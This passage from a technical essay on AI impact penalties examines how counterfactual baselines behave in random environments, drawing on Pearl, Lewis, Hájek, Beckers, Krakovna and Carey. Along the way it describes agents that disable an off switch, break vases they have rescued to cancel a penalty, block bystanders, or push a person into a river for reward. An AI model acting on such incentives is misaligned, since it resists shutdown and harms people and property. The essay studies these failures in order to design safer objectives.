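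A visitor who can't see the agent is like Lucky's coin, so the baseline should keep that visitor's behaviour fixed. A visitor who sees the agent and walks around it is like a coin that Lucky tosses himself, and it is much less clear what the baseline should include in that case.

Some philosophers reject the usual verdict on Lucky. In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2022) argues that people are wrong to infer counterfactual independence from causal independence. Loewenstein also questions whether Lucky would have won. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes proposes rewinding the world to a time when the supposed event still had a reasonable probability, then calculating the probability of the outcome from there. Applied directly to Lucky, this gives a 50% chance of winning.

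A designer can keep the visitor's behaviour fixed without settling this dispute. The baseline is meant to filter out changes that the agent didn't cause, and keeping the visitor's behaviour fixed does that whatever the right verdict on Lucky's bet. But Loewenstein also points out a circularity that does affect designers. If we need facts about causation to evaluate counterfactuals, we can't use counterfactuals to explain what causation is. Similarly, a designer can't use a baseline to work out from scratch which changes the agent caused, because building the baseline requires knowing which events the agent can affect.

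### Coins that nobody tossed

According to Robert Stalnaker, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which A happened. His logic allows only one such world, which leads to *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz explain in *Illusions of Commutativity* that this suggests there is a fact about how any unflipped coin would have landed.

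Some linguistic evidence supports the principle. As Todd and colleagues note, "it's not true that the coin would have landed heads" seems to mean the same as "the coin would not have landed heads". In *Talking about worlds*, Mandelkern defends the principle using people's confidence in conditionals. Most people would give a 50% probability to the claim that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads. If the possibility of tails made the claim false, they should give it zero probability.

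In a 1984 story by Stalnaker, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads and Tweedledum is sure it was tails, so one of them must be right. In a second story, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right unless some further fact settles the matter, so he does not conclude that unflipped coins have hidden results.

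Stalnaker reconciles this with conditional excluded middle by allowing several equally good choices of the most similar world. The coin lands either heads or tails on every choice, so "heads or tails" is true, but neither result holds on all of them. Similarly, inaction would have led to one baseline state, but there may be no fact about which. A penalty still has to be a number, so the designer needs to weight the possible states, and the obvious weights are their probabilities.

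David Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle. The blog post *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* explains that, on his analysis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. If the heads and tails worlds are equally close, it is false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails, though it might have landed either way. The verdict on Lucky depends on whether the actual result of the toss counts towards similarity.

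Hájek goes further in *Most Counterfactuals are False* and argues that any chance of a different outcome, however small, makes a "would" claim false. Suppose a coin lands tails with probability one in a million, and that this is rare enough to make it true that the coin would land heads if tossed. The same would hold for each of 100 million tosses, so the coin would never land tails. But the expected number of tails is 100, and the probability of getting none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. By the same rule, the coin would land tails at least once, which is a contradiction.

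Quantum mechanics gives almost any ordinary event a tiny chance of going differently, so Hájek concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". Such sentences can still be appropriate to say, and claims about the chances themselves can be true, such as the claim that a fair coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. A designer who accepts this argument should use the interventional distribution.

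The argument also rules out using the most likely outcome of inaction as the baseline. In a building with a hundred rooms, each containing a vase with a 90% chance of surviving, the baseline would be a hundred intact vases, an outcome with a probability of only 0.003%. An idle agent would be penalized for ten broken vases on average, and it could avoid the penalty by stopping the visitors.

A few philosophers believe there are facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains. *Contra counterfactism*, also by Hájek, criticizes this view. If the view were right, every run would have a single baseline state, but the designer could not find out what it was.

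### Pearl and Dawid on the noise

In a structural causal model, the noise and the action together determine one outcome, so uniqueness holds by construction. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, argues that the noise stands for all the other real conditions that could influence the outcome. For a patient, these include biological and psychological factors before and after treatment. If the treatment and the outcome each have two values, these conditions can have only four effects: recovery with or without treatment, no recovery either way, recovery only with treatment, or recovery only without it.

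Pearl compares this to Laplace's picture of nature, in which the laws are deterministic and events look random only because we don't know all the conditions. Only quantum phenomena might conflict with this picture. On this view, the counterfactual baseline is one definite state even when the visitor reacts to the agent, though the designer may know only its probability.

Pearl was replying to the statistician Philip Dawid's "Causal inference without counterfactuals" (2000). Dawid objected that we can never observe counterfactuals or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposed that models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The aligned and opposed models of Swap violate this requirement because they predict the same rate of breakage but imply different answers about whether Swap does any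 damage. A designer who follows Dawid would compare probabilities given what was known before the agent acted, as Dawid and Senn recommend for doctors.

Pearl replies that a conclusion's dependence on untestable assumptions matters only if the conclusion has practical consequences, and in that case we can use those consequences to test the assumptions. His example is a person whose headache goes away after taking an aspirin. To find out whether the aspirin was responsible, we could monitor how the same person responds to aspirin in later headaches, provided that their characteristics stay the same.

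This works only if the relevant noise is a lasting trait. Suppose aspirin always works and half of all untreated headaches go away on their own. If this is because half of all people always recover unaided, leaving someone's next headache untreated will show whether this one would have gone away without aspirin. But if each headache has an independent 50% chance of going away, the outcome of the next one gives no evidence about this one.

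An impact penalty is also a counterexample to the dilemma. Choosing the opposed model over the aligned one matters in practice, because it can stop the agent from using Swap, but the designer can never tell from the rate of breakage whether that choice was right.

Pearl defends counterfactuals as tools too. Greek astronomers speculated about things they couldn't observe, while the Babylonians mostly made accurate predictions, but a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the size of the Earth. Pearl concludes that scientists should be free to choose their theories as long as they ask testable questions. This supports using structural models to derive results that one can check, but not a penalty for Swap that depends on an arbitrary coupling.

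### Models with several possible outcomes

In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) keeps counterfactuals but allows them to have more than one possible outcome. If a patient gets no treatment and doesn't recover, a deterministic model needs hidden variables that determine whether she would have recovered with treatment. Beckers lets a variable's causes leave several values possible, so that with treatment she might have recovered and might not have.

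To keep the connection with the actual run, Beckers goes through the variables in causal order. A variable keeps its actual value if its causes are unchanged, as under Shpitser and Pearl's rule. If any of its causes differ, it gets a new value according to the model's ordinary probabilities. The toss has the same causes whether or not Lucky bets, so it keeps its actual result and he wins his bet.

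The same rule gives a baseline that keeps only part of the run fixed. Suppose the agent steps to the left and the visitor breaks the vase. If the visitor can't see the agent, the vase is also broken in the baseline, but if the visitor reacts to the agent, it is broken there with probability 0.1.

Fausto Barbero's rival theory keeps the actual values only of variables that the intervention can't influence. According to Beckers, this means that if Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, we can't conclude that it would have landed heads if she had flipped it. Barbero's rule would be a problem for an impact penalty if the visitor reacts to the agent. Even an agent that does nothing would be compared with a baseline in which the visitor is drawn again, which would bring back the 0.18 penalty for doing nothing. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which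 develops the rival theory, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's, because the alternative worlds differ from ours only as much as the supposition requires.

Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that Pearl's hidden variables may not exist even if the world is deterministic. Suppose the most detailed possible description of a system has three states, 1, 2 and 3, each leading to a different outcome. A coarser model records only whether the system is in state 1. If it isn't, two outcomes are possible, so making the model deterministic requires another variable to separate state 2 from state 3. Beckers requires every combination of values in a causal model to be possible, so this variable would also need two values when the system is in state 1. But there are no finer differences within state 1 for those values to describe.

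Beckers objects to the obvious solution of recording all three states, arguing that we have no good general criterion for choosing the variables and that concepts such as inflation and civil war have no agreed translation into microscopic states. The visitor's clumsiness is probably another such concept.

Beckers therefore treats a variable's outcomes under different causes as independent, which removes the need to choose a coupling. Dawid briefly suggested the same assumption in 2000 for models that include every relevant factor. That condition is demanding. Suppose one visitor in ten is drunk, and drunk visitors always break the vase wherever the agent stands, while sober ones never do. If the vase breaks, a model that leaves out drunkenness gives a 90% chance that it would have survived had the agent done nothing, when the true chance is zero.

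The table shows what each position implies for the baseline after the agent has stepped left and the visitor has broken the vase. None of these authors discusses the visitor, so the entries apply their general principles. The entries for Stalnaker and Lewis assume that the visitor's actual behaviour counts towards similarity, and the entry for Fernandes assumes that we rewind to a time before the visitor's behaviour is settled.

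| Position | Visitor can't see the agent | Visitor reacts to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Broken | One state, which depends on unmodelled conditions |
| Stalnaker | Broken | One state, but perhaps no fact about which |
| Lewis | Broken | Either state is possible |
| Beckers | Broken | 90% intact, 10% broken |
| Hájek, Fernandes and Dawid | 90% intact, 10% broken | 90% intact, 10% broken |

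Beckers's baseline seems the most useful of these, but it matters how the designer compares it with the actual outcome. If the visitor reacts to the agent, the expected penalty for losses is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a step to the left and zero for guarding the vase. An agent whose task requires it to move would again have a reason to stop the visitor.

The designer can avoid this by keeping the unaffected events fixed and comparing probabilities for everything else. The vase then has a 10% chance of breaking whether the agent steps left or stands still, so the step has no penalty. Swap still has an expected penalty of 0.09 for losses if the visitor can't see the agent, but it has none if the visitor reacts to the agent. In that case, without uniqueness, there is no fact about whether this particular vase would have survived.

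### Whether the source of the randomness matters

Whether a random event is indeterministic or only unpredictable makes no difference if the agent can't affect it. Lucky's coin is indeterministic, and most philosophers still keep its result fixed. They would do the same if the result depended on tiny air currents that nobody had measured.

Determinism may not settle what would have happened to events that the agent does affect. Each precise way of standing still would lead to one outcome, but "if the agent had stood still" doesn't specify where or how it would have stood, and small differences could change the visitor's path. Hájek argues separately from this kind of imprecision that most counterfactuals are false. Beckers reports that Pearl himself concluded in 2017 that giving precise probabilities to interventions that someone could carry out in several ways requires ad hoc metaphysical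 assumptions.

In a computer program, the no-op can be exact and the random seed determines everything that follows. But people often ignore this kind of determinism too. Beckers gives the example of large language models, which use deterministic programs to generate their random numbers. Most people treat those programs as an implementation detail and describe the model's output as probabilistic.

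An example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, which Beckers discusses, shows that ignorance and real chance can call for the same treatment. A person must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet, and dies using the six-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two guns' outcomes as independent, whether the spin is truly random or only unpredictable, so the person would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with the seven-chamber gun. Under monotonicity, the chance would have been only 1/7, which is hard to believe when the guns and spins are separate. The figure is so low because the seven-chamber gun is only slightly safer, so monotonicity implies that most people killed by the six-chamber gun would also have died with the other.

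An impact penalty should therefore depend on whether the agent affects a random event, not on whether the event is truly random. Suppose two machines each have a 10% chance of smashing a vase, one triggered by radioactive decay and the other by a deterministic program that nobody has inspected. The owner has no reason to want different penalties for interfering with them. But the designer has a reason to inspect the program, because doing so may reveal in advance which vases the machine will smash, while inspecting the radioactive material could not.

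## Effects that unfold over time

The visitor's room has one random event and one decision. Most tasks take many steps, and early actions can have consequences much later, with other random events in between. A designer then has to choose between running the baseline policy from the start of the episode and restarting it at every step from the agent's current state.

Restarting the stepwise baseline makes the agent's own earlier effects part of the default, which causes most of the baseline's problems. In a random environment, restarting also makes every past chance event part of the default. This is desirable, because the agent should not be penalized for an earlier storm.

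### Inaction rollouts

The plain stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes more than one step. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still in the air one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues deal with this through *inaction rollouts*, simulations in which the agent does nothing from that point on. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

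Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues use every later moment, with weights that shrink over time. Let V be one of the values that the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of some state. The *rollout value* of a state s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction from s. The penalty depends on the difference between the rollout values of the baseline state and the actual state. A program can compute them without simulating each rollout to the end, because

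RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

where I(s) is the state that one step of inaction leads to. (The paper prints the formula with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which does not match its own definition.)

In a random environment there is no single I(s), and Krakovna and colleagues state the recursion only for deterministic environments. In one of their experiments, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. That environment is random, so they report no results for the stepwise baseline. With the ordinary inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses, and left it alone if the measure also counted gains.

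For those two measures, the recursion is easy to extend. One replaces RV(I(s)) with its average over the states that inaction might lead to:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, no-op) · RV(s′)

The penalty then compares two averages, so an agent that takes the no-op receives no penalty. Unreachability is harder to extend because its rollout version compares the two rollouts state by state. The designer has to decide whether both rollouts get the same noise.

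### The door and the wind

Rollouts don't capture every delayed effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would leave the door open. One step later, the baseline already includes the open door, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

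If the baseline runs from the start, it is a day on which the agent stayed at home and the door stayed shut. The agent then has a reason to close the door, which is why Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. (Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum *LessWrong*.) An agent accelerates a car along a straight road. If it then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent was already penalized for this outcome when it accelerated, so it receives no penalty for running the light and would probably be penalized for stopping.

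Lindner and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rollouts, which assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. The penalty for jumping, for example, can't take into account how the agent plans to land. They suggest that the rollout from the actual state follow the agent's own policy, while the baseline rollout still assumes inaction. An agent that intends to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it. But once the door is open, closing it still doesn't reduce the penalty, so an agent that replans at every step would leave it open.

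In a version of the example with random wind, 60% of days are calm, 30% are breezy and 10% are stormy, whatever the agent does. A breeze breaks the vase only if the door is open, but a storm blows in a loose window and breaks the vase either way. The penalty, without discounting, is the amount by which the chance of a broken vase exceeds the chance under the baseline.

When the agent opens the door, the stepwise penalty is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The table gives the penalty for then leaving the door open, both before the agent knows the weather and on each kind of day.

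| Baseline | Weather unknown | Calm | Breeze | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted at each step, with rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the start, original probabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From the start, same weather | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the restarted baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door even when it can feel the breeze. If the measure also penalizes gains, the penalty for closing the door is 0.3 before the agent knows the weather and 1 on a breezy day, because closing it saves a vase that would have broken by default.

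In the second row, the baseline still uses the original 10% risk after the weather is known. On a stormy day the agent's penalty is 0.9, even if it stayed at home. The average penalty for staying at home is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as with an independently sampled baseline, and the agent could avoid it by guarding the vase. A designer who compares distributions must either compare them once for the whole policy, using what was known at the start, or update the baseline's probabilities whenever there is new information about events that the agent can't affect.

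The third row includes that update. On a stormy day the vase would have broken anyway, so leaving the door open incurs no penalty. An agent that can observe the wind will close the door on breezy days, while one that can't will close it every day, as long as the effort reduces its reward by less than 0.3β. Sharing the noise from the start thus keeps the useful part of restarting, which is treating the storm as given, without also treating the open door as given.

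### Offsetting when chance is involved

Designers want an agent to offset some of its effects, for example by closing the door, but they don't want it to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Chance changes how an agent would carry out this unwanted offsetting.

Suppose a catch at the end of the belt stops the vase from falling in half of all runs. The agent gets a one-off reward for taking the vase off the belt, and can then keep it safe or break it in one of several ways. The table gives the penalties, using the total variation distance to compare distributions.

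| After the rescue | Comparing distributions | Same run, any mismatch | Same run, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and break it on heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Break it if the catch would have failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always break it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that compares distributions can remove its whole penalty by tossing a coin to decide whether to break a vase, but this doesn't help when the comparison uses shared noise. The agent can then reduce the penalty only by breaking the vases that would have fallen, which requires knowing which ones they are. If it can't see which vases are caught, it has no reason to break any.

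That protection depends on how likely the catch is to fail. If it fails in 90% of runs and the agent can't see it, the penalty is 0.9 for keeping the vase and 0.1 for always breaking it. The agent then breaks every vase, including the one in ten that would have been fine on the belt. Counting only losses removes the incentive to break vases, but the measures that counted only losses were the ones that led agents to disable the off switch.

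For the deterministic belt, Krakovna and colleagues propose a task reward for every moment the vase is whole, and this fix still works when the belt is random. Suppose the agent receives a reward of c for each step the vase is whole, and the penalty at each step has weight β. If the penalty compares distributions, each percentage point added to the chance of breakage, up to the baseline rate, lowers the penalty by 0.01β and the expected reward by 0.01c per step. If it compares outcomes under shared noise, breaking a vase that would have fallen lowers the penalty by β and the reward by c per step. In both cases the agent keeps the vase whole if c is greater than β, the same condition as on the deterministic belt.

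The same condition decides whether the agent rescues the vase. The rescue raises the chance of an intact vase from one half to one, which is worth c/2, and adds β/2 to the penalty. A reward large enough to motivate the rescue is therefore also large enough to prevent the agent from undoing it. A one-off reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent keeps it even after undoing the rescue.

Besides the incentive to resist shutdown, Lindner and colleagues object to this repair because many tasks have no state that marks them as finished, and because a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded state. Random events give the agent more opportunities to do so. Suppose the agent puts the rescued vase in the visitor's room, where it has a 10% chance of getting knocked over. Stopping the visitor is then worth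 0.1c per step. With the mismatch measure and shared noise, stopping the visitor doesn't change the average penalty for the vase, since half of the vases saved from the visitor would have broken on the belt and half would not. The agent will therefore stop the visitor, and the formal definition doesn't count this as interference, because keeping the vase whole has become the task.

Lindner and colleagues prefer to separate the two kinds of offsetting with a causal graph of the environment. The agent may not undo anything that the goal state causes, but it may undo everything else. It therefore may not break the vase after rescuing it, since the rescue is why the vase is intact, but it may close the door it opened, since reaching the store did not cause the door to be open. Lindner and colleagues do not settle how to extend this rule to tasks without a goal state.

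As a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, Vika suggests running the baseline from the start but restarting it whenever the agent receives a task reward. Rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode account for damage that has yet to happen. On the random belt, the baseline restarts when the agent is rewarded for the rescue. The default is then a vase safely off the belt, whatever the catch would have done, so neither the coin toss nor selective breaking reduces the penalty. In the door example, the agent receives the reward at the store, after it has decided whether to close the door. The rollout from the store adds 0.3 if the door is open and nothing if it is shut. This works only because of the timing. If the agent were also rewarded for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door already open, and the agent would have no reason to close it.

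A baseline that runs from the start also makes learning harder, because the penalty no longer depends only on the agent's latest step. Without randomness, a program only has to track how many steps have passed, but with shared noise it must also track the random outcomes so far, for example by carrying the baseline state along with the actual one. Vika proposes sampling a single baseline state from an inaction rollout to avoid tracking the time. In a random environment, sampling the baseline separately from the actual run would again give the agent an incentive to suppress randomness.

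### When the record stops being informative

Sharing noise over a long episode requires knowing what effects the same chance events would have had in a world that has been diverging from the actual one since the first step. Outside a simulator, one has to infer this from the recorded run.

Kazemi and colleagues study how this inference weakens as the two paths separate. They want to explain outcomes, for example by finding a treatment that would have saved a patient whose recorded outcome was bad. In the Gumbel-max model they use, the record carries no information once the two paths have no possible next state in common. The prediction is then an ordinary interventional one, although it still appears to be about this particular patient.

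They say the recorded path has *1-step influence* on an imagined state and action at time t if at least one next state is possible from both the imagined pair and the recorded pair at time t. This is too strict for many purposes, because it can confine the imagined path to the recorded one. They therefore define *k-step influence*, which requires only that some path of k steps from the imagined state passes through a point with 1-step influence. If fewer than k steps of the record remain, they assume the condition holds.

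To fix this, they search only among paths that satisfy the condition. The algorithm lists the states that could have followed each recorded step and searches backwards for all states within k steps of them. It then deletes every action that might lead outside this set and finds the best policy using the remaining actions. Larger values of k allow wider departures from the record.

The experiments used three simulated problems. In a grid world, the recorded path fell into a dangerous square at time 3. The imagined agent could do no better for k up to 6, but from k = 7 it could reach the goal and earn the highest possible value. In an epidemic with one infected person and nine healthy ones, the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Without any constraint on influence, the best single change was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ended the outbreak. With the constraint, outcomes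 improved gradually as k rose from 3. In a simulation of sepsis, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy for a patient who had merely done badly, but a catastrophic record required much larger values. In the epidemic model, only 210 of 19,355 states satisfied the condition at k = 7, so a record can inform only a small part of the world.

This remedy isn't available for an impact penalty. Someone looking for an explanation can choose an alternative that stays close to the recorded run, but for a penalty the baseline policy determines the alternative. If doing nothing would have led far from the recorded run, the designer can detect that the record no longer helps but can't pick a more convenient baseline.

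### How quickly the link fades

The complete loss of influence comes from the Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues show that when two actions have no next state in common, the causal models that fit the data still give different counterfactual answers, and the interventional answer is only one of them. Their two extra assumptions place no restriction on this case, so they do not narrow the ranges once the paths have separated. Lally and colleagues warn that loose ranges quickly compound over several steps.

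Suppose that a different visitor comes to the visitor's room every day and breaks the vase with probability 10% if it is still whole. On the first morning the agent steps to the left and stays there. The table gives the probability that the vase would also be intact if the agent had stood still, given that it has in fact survived so far, and shows how fast this probability changes.

| Model of the room | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
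|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one function for the whole state | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| One function, every causal model that fits | 0.89 to 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 |
| Separate function for the visitors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the Gumbel-max row, the baseline room gets a newly drawn visitor each day. Because the agent once stepped to the left, the average penalty for losses, measured on the last day, is 0.09 after one day and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 after ten. The agent incurs no penalty if it blocks every visitor, so its incentive to interfere is more than twice as large after ten days as after one.

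Using the worst case over all causal models again makes the agent overcautious. Lally and colleagues found that in one of their grid worlds, worst-case policies stayed closer to the recorded path than Gumbel-max policies did, because the ranges are narrowest there. When they also estimate the transition probabilities from data, the worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce.

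The link in the third row of the table does not fade, because nothing the agent did affects the visitors. How long the link lasts depends on what the agent has disturbed, and the number of steps matters only because disturbances spread. Even a simulator can lose the link if it doesn't tie each random number to a particular event. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that, without this matching, paired simulations of disease quickly stop resembling each other after their first difference.

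The designer still has to decide which events in the two simulations count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient with a clinic appointment, who sees one health worker in the first simulation and a different one in the second because the first worker is absent. If the random number is assigned to the appointment, the patient gets the same number in both simulations. If it is assigned to the pair of people, the second meeting has no counterpart in the first simulation, and the question of whether this patient would have caught the infection has no answer. Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can make this modelling choice automatically. The longer an episode lasts, the more events depend on the choice, because absences lead to other absences and people meet who otherwise would not have.

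### Penalties over long horizons

Over a long horizon, a designer can still hold fixed the events that the agent doesn't affect and compare probabilities for everything else. But in a chaotic environment, the agent's actions affect more of the world as time passes, so fewer events can be held fixed.

A baseline from the start gives an agent a reason to wait before doing damage. Suppose the agent keeps visitors away from a vase, and after some weeks nobody can say whether the vase would have survived without its help. From then on, the penalty compares only probabilities, so the agent can break the vase with the usual probability and incur no penalty. It would have been penalized for doing the same on the first day, when the visitor's behaviour was still known. A stepwise penalty would apply on any day, because it compares breaking the vase with leaving it alone from that moment on, but it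 would not give the agent a reason to keep visitors away. A designer who wants both effects would have to combine a stepwise penalty for new damage with a baseline from the start for damage the agent can still prevent, and set their weights so that the agent never gains by breaking what it has rescued.

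## Effects that run through particular causal paths and other agents

The penalties described so far depend on how far the world ends up from its baseline, regardless of how the change came about. But the agent in the visitor's room can smash the vase directly, block the visitor, or startle the visitor into knocking the vase over. A definition that treats these routes differently needs a model that includes the agent's goal as well as the causes of events.

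### Incentives to control and incentives to affect

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph with three kinds of node: chance nodes for ordinary variables, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what it maximizes. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause, and an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent observes before choosing. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram describes an ordinary structural causal model.

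Suppose again that the visitor is in the way and that stopping the visitor is worth g in task reward. The diagram then has five arrows:

- visitor's clumsiness → visitor's behaviour
- agent's action → visitor's behaviour
- agent's action → vase
- visitor's behaviour → vase
- visitor's behaviour → task reward

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines two incentives on such diagrams. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, but give a variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes the expected utility U under every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X:

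E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U]

Both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the path has to start at the decision. A chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but if none of its moves can bring that about, the benefit does not affect how it plays.

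An *impact incentive* also covers effects that don't help the agent. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X and the value it would take under a baseline policy with the same noise exceeds some threshold. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from X to the utility node.

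| Variable | Control incentive possible | Impact incentive possible |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's clumsiness | No | No |
| Visitor's behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Vase, no impact penalty | No | Yes |
| Vase, with an impact penalty | Yes | Yes |

The graph shows only which incentives are possible, and whether they exist depends on the numbers. Without a penalty, Guard and Swap both earn g. If the visitor behaved as under inaction, either policy would earn nothing, so there is a control incentive on the visitor's behaviour. The vase doesn't affect the reward, but with shared noise it differs from its baseline in 10% of runs under Guard and 18% under Swap. No policy that keeps the visitor out brings this below 10% unless the agent can tell which visitors are clumsy, so there is an impact incentive on the vase for any threshold below 0.10. In ordinary language, the agent moves the visitor as a means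 and changes the vase as a side effect. Carey proves that two formal definitions of intention have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive.

An impact penalty adds an arrow from the vase to the agent's utility. Carey points out that this creates a control incentive on the vase, which the penalty is meant to protect. A control incentive need not be an incentive to interfere. With shared noise and no task, for example, the agent does best by standing still, yet it has a control incentive because its penalty would rise from 0 to 0.18 if the vase ended up as it would under Swap.

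The control incentive requires counterfactuals because its definition combines the results of two decisions in a single run. Carey's definition of the impact incentive also uses counterfactuals, but it could be replaced by a comparison of the distribution of X under the two policies. That comparison requires only interventions, which experiments can measure. With this substitute, the result for the vase changes. The impact incentive disappears because swap is one of the optimal policies and leaves the distribution unchanged.

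Both incentives also depend on what we count as the agent. Carey gives the example of a program that learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. If its goal is the reward, the next state lies on a path from its action to its goal, so it has a control incentive on that state. If its goal is only to pick the highest Q-value, a number it computes from the present state and the action, no such path exists. The program and its behaviour are the same under either description, so an engineer can't make a system safer by choosing the diagram with fewer incentives.

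### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these diagrams to remove control incentives. It focuses on *delicate* parts of the state, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Its main example is the preferences of people who use a recommender system. Nobody wants to specify which preferences people should have, but a system rewarded for clicks can benefit from making its users more predictable.

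They split the state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. They then cut every arrow into Z from the agent's present and later actions, and every arrow into later values of Z from the parts of S that those actions can change. The arrows out of Z stay, so the agent's plans still take account of people's preferences. When the agent evaluates an action a, it uses the value that Z would have had under a default action ā:

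value of a = E[U with action a and Z set to Z(ā)]

No path now leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on Z. The designer can find Z(ā) by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its current value.

In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it sees no benefit in pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

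Experiments generally can't identify Z(ā) together with the effects of a over more than one step. Suppose the agent's position affects both its reward and a user's preferences. The calculation then requires the new position for the reward and the default position for the preferences in the same run. A simulator can provide this. Without one, the designer has to approximate, but errors do less damage here than in an impact penalty with an independently sampled baseline. A badly estimated Z(ā) makes the agent plan for the wrong world, but the agent still can't gain anything by changing Z.

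Z can still change after the incentive is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating Z(ā) slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

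Such an objective therefore makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, but say that nobody has a good way to prove that anything is stable. A vase is unstable, so an agent with a path-specific objective for the vase will break it if it stands on the shortest route across a room.

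Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives to prevent deliberate manipulation, and impact penalties when a variable should stay near a known value. His example for impact penalties is a recommender that should stop other people's propaganda from making its users more extreme. A penalty with an inaction baseline would not do this, because the propaganda would have made users more extreme even if the recommender had done nothing. The penalty would need something like a starting-state baseline, which also gives the recommender an incentive to interfere with changes that users choose for themselves.

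### Cutting the path through the visitor

The same cut is more useful inside an impact penalty. Suppose the designer calculates the penalty as if the visitor always behaved as under inaction, so that the penalty covers only the agent's direct effects on the vase. Under Guard, the imagined visitor still comes in and breaks the vase 10% of the time, as under inaction. Under Swap, the visitor and the agent's device can each break the vase, so it breaks with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The table compares distributions and adds a policy called Startle, in which the agent makes every visitor knock the vase over.

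| Policy | Penalty, all paths | Penalty, path through the visitor cut |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.10 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 0.09 |
| Startle | 0.90 | 0 |

With the path cut, a comparison of distributions detects Swap, which it otherwise misses. The comparison needs no assumption about how to pair the outcomes of two actions, because the designer can let visitors in, run the device and count broken vases. The cut also removes any reason to stop the visitor, since the vases that Guard saves no longer count. But Startle, which destroys every vase, now has no penalty.

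### Blaming the agent for what people do

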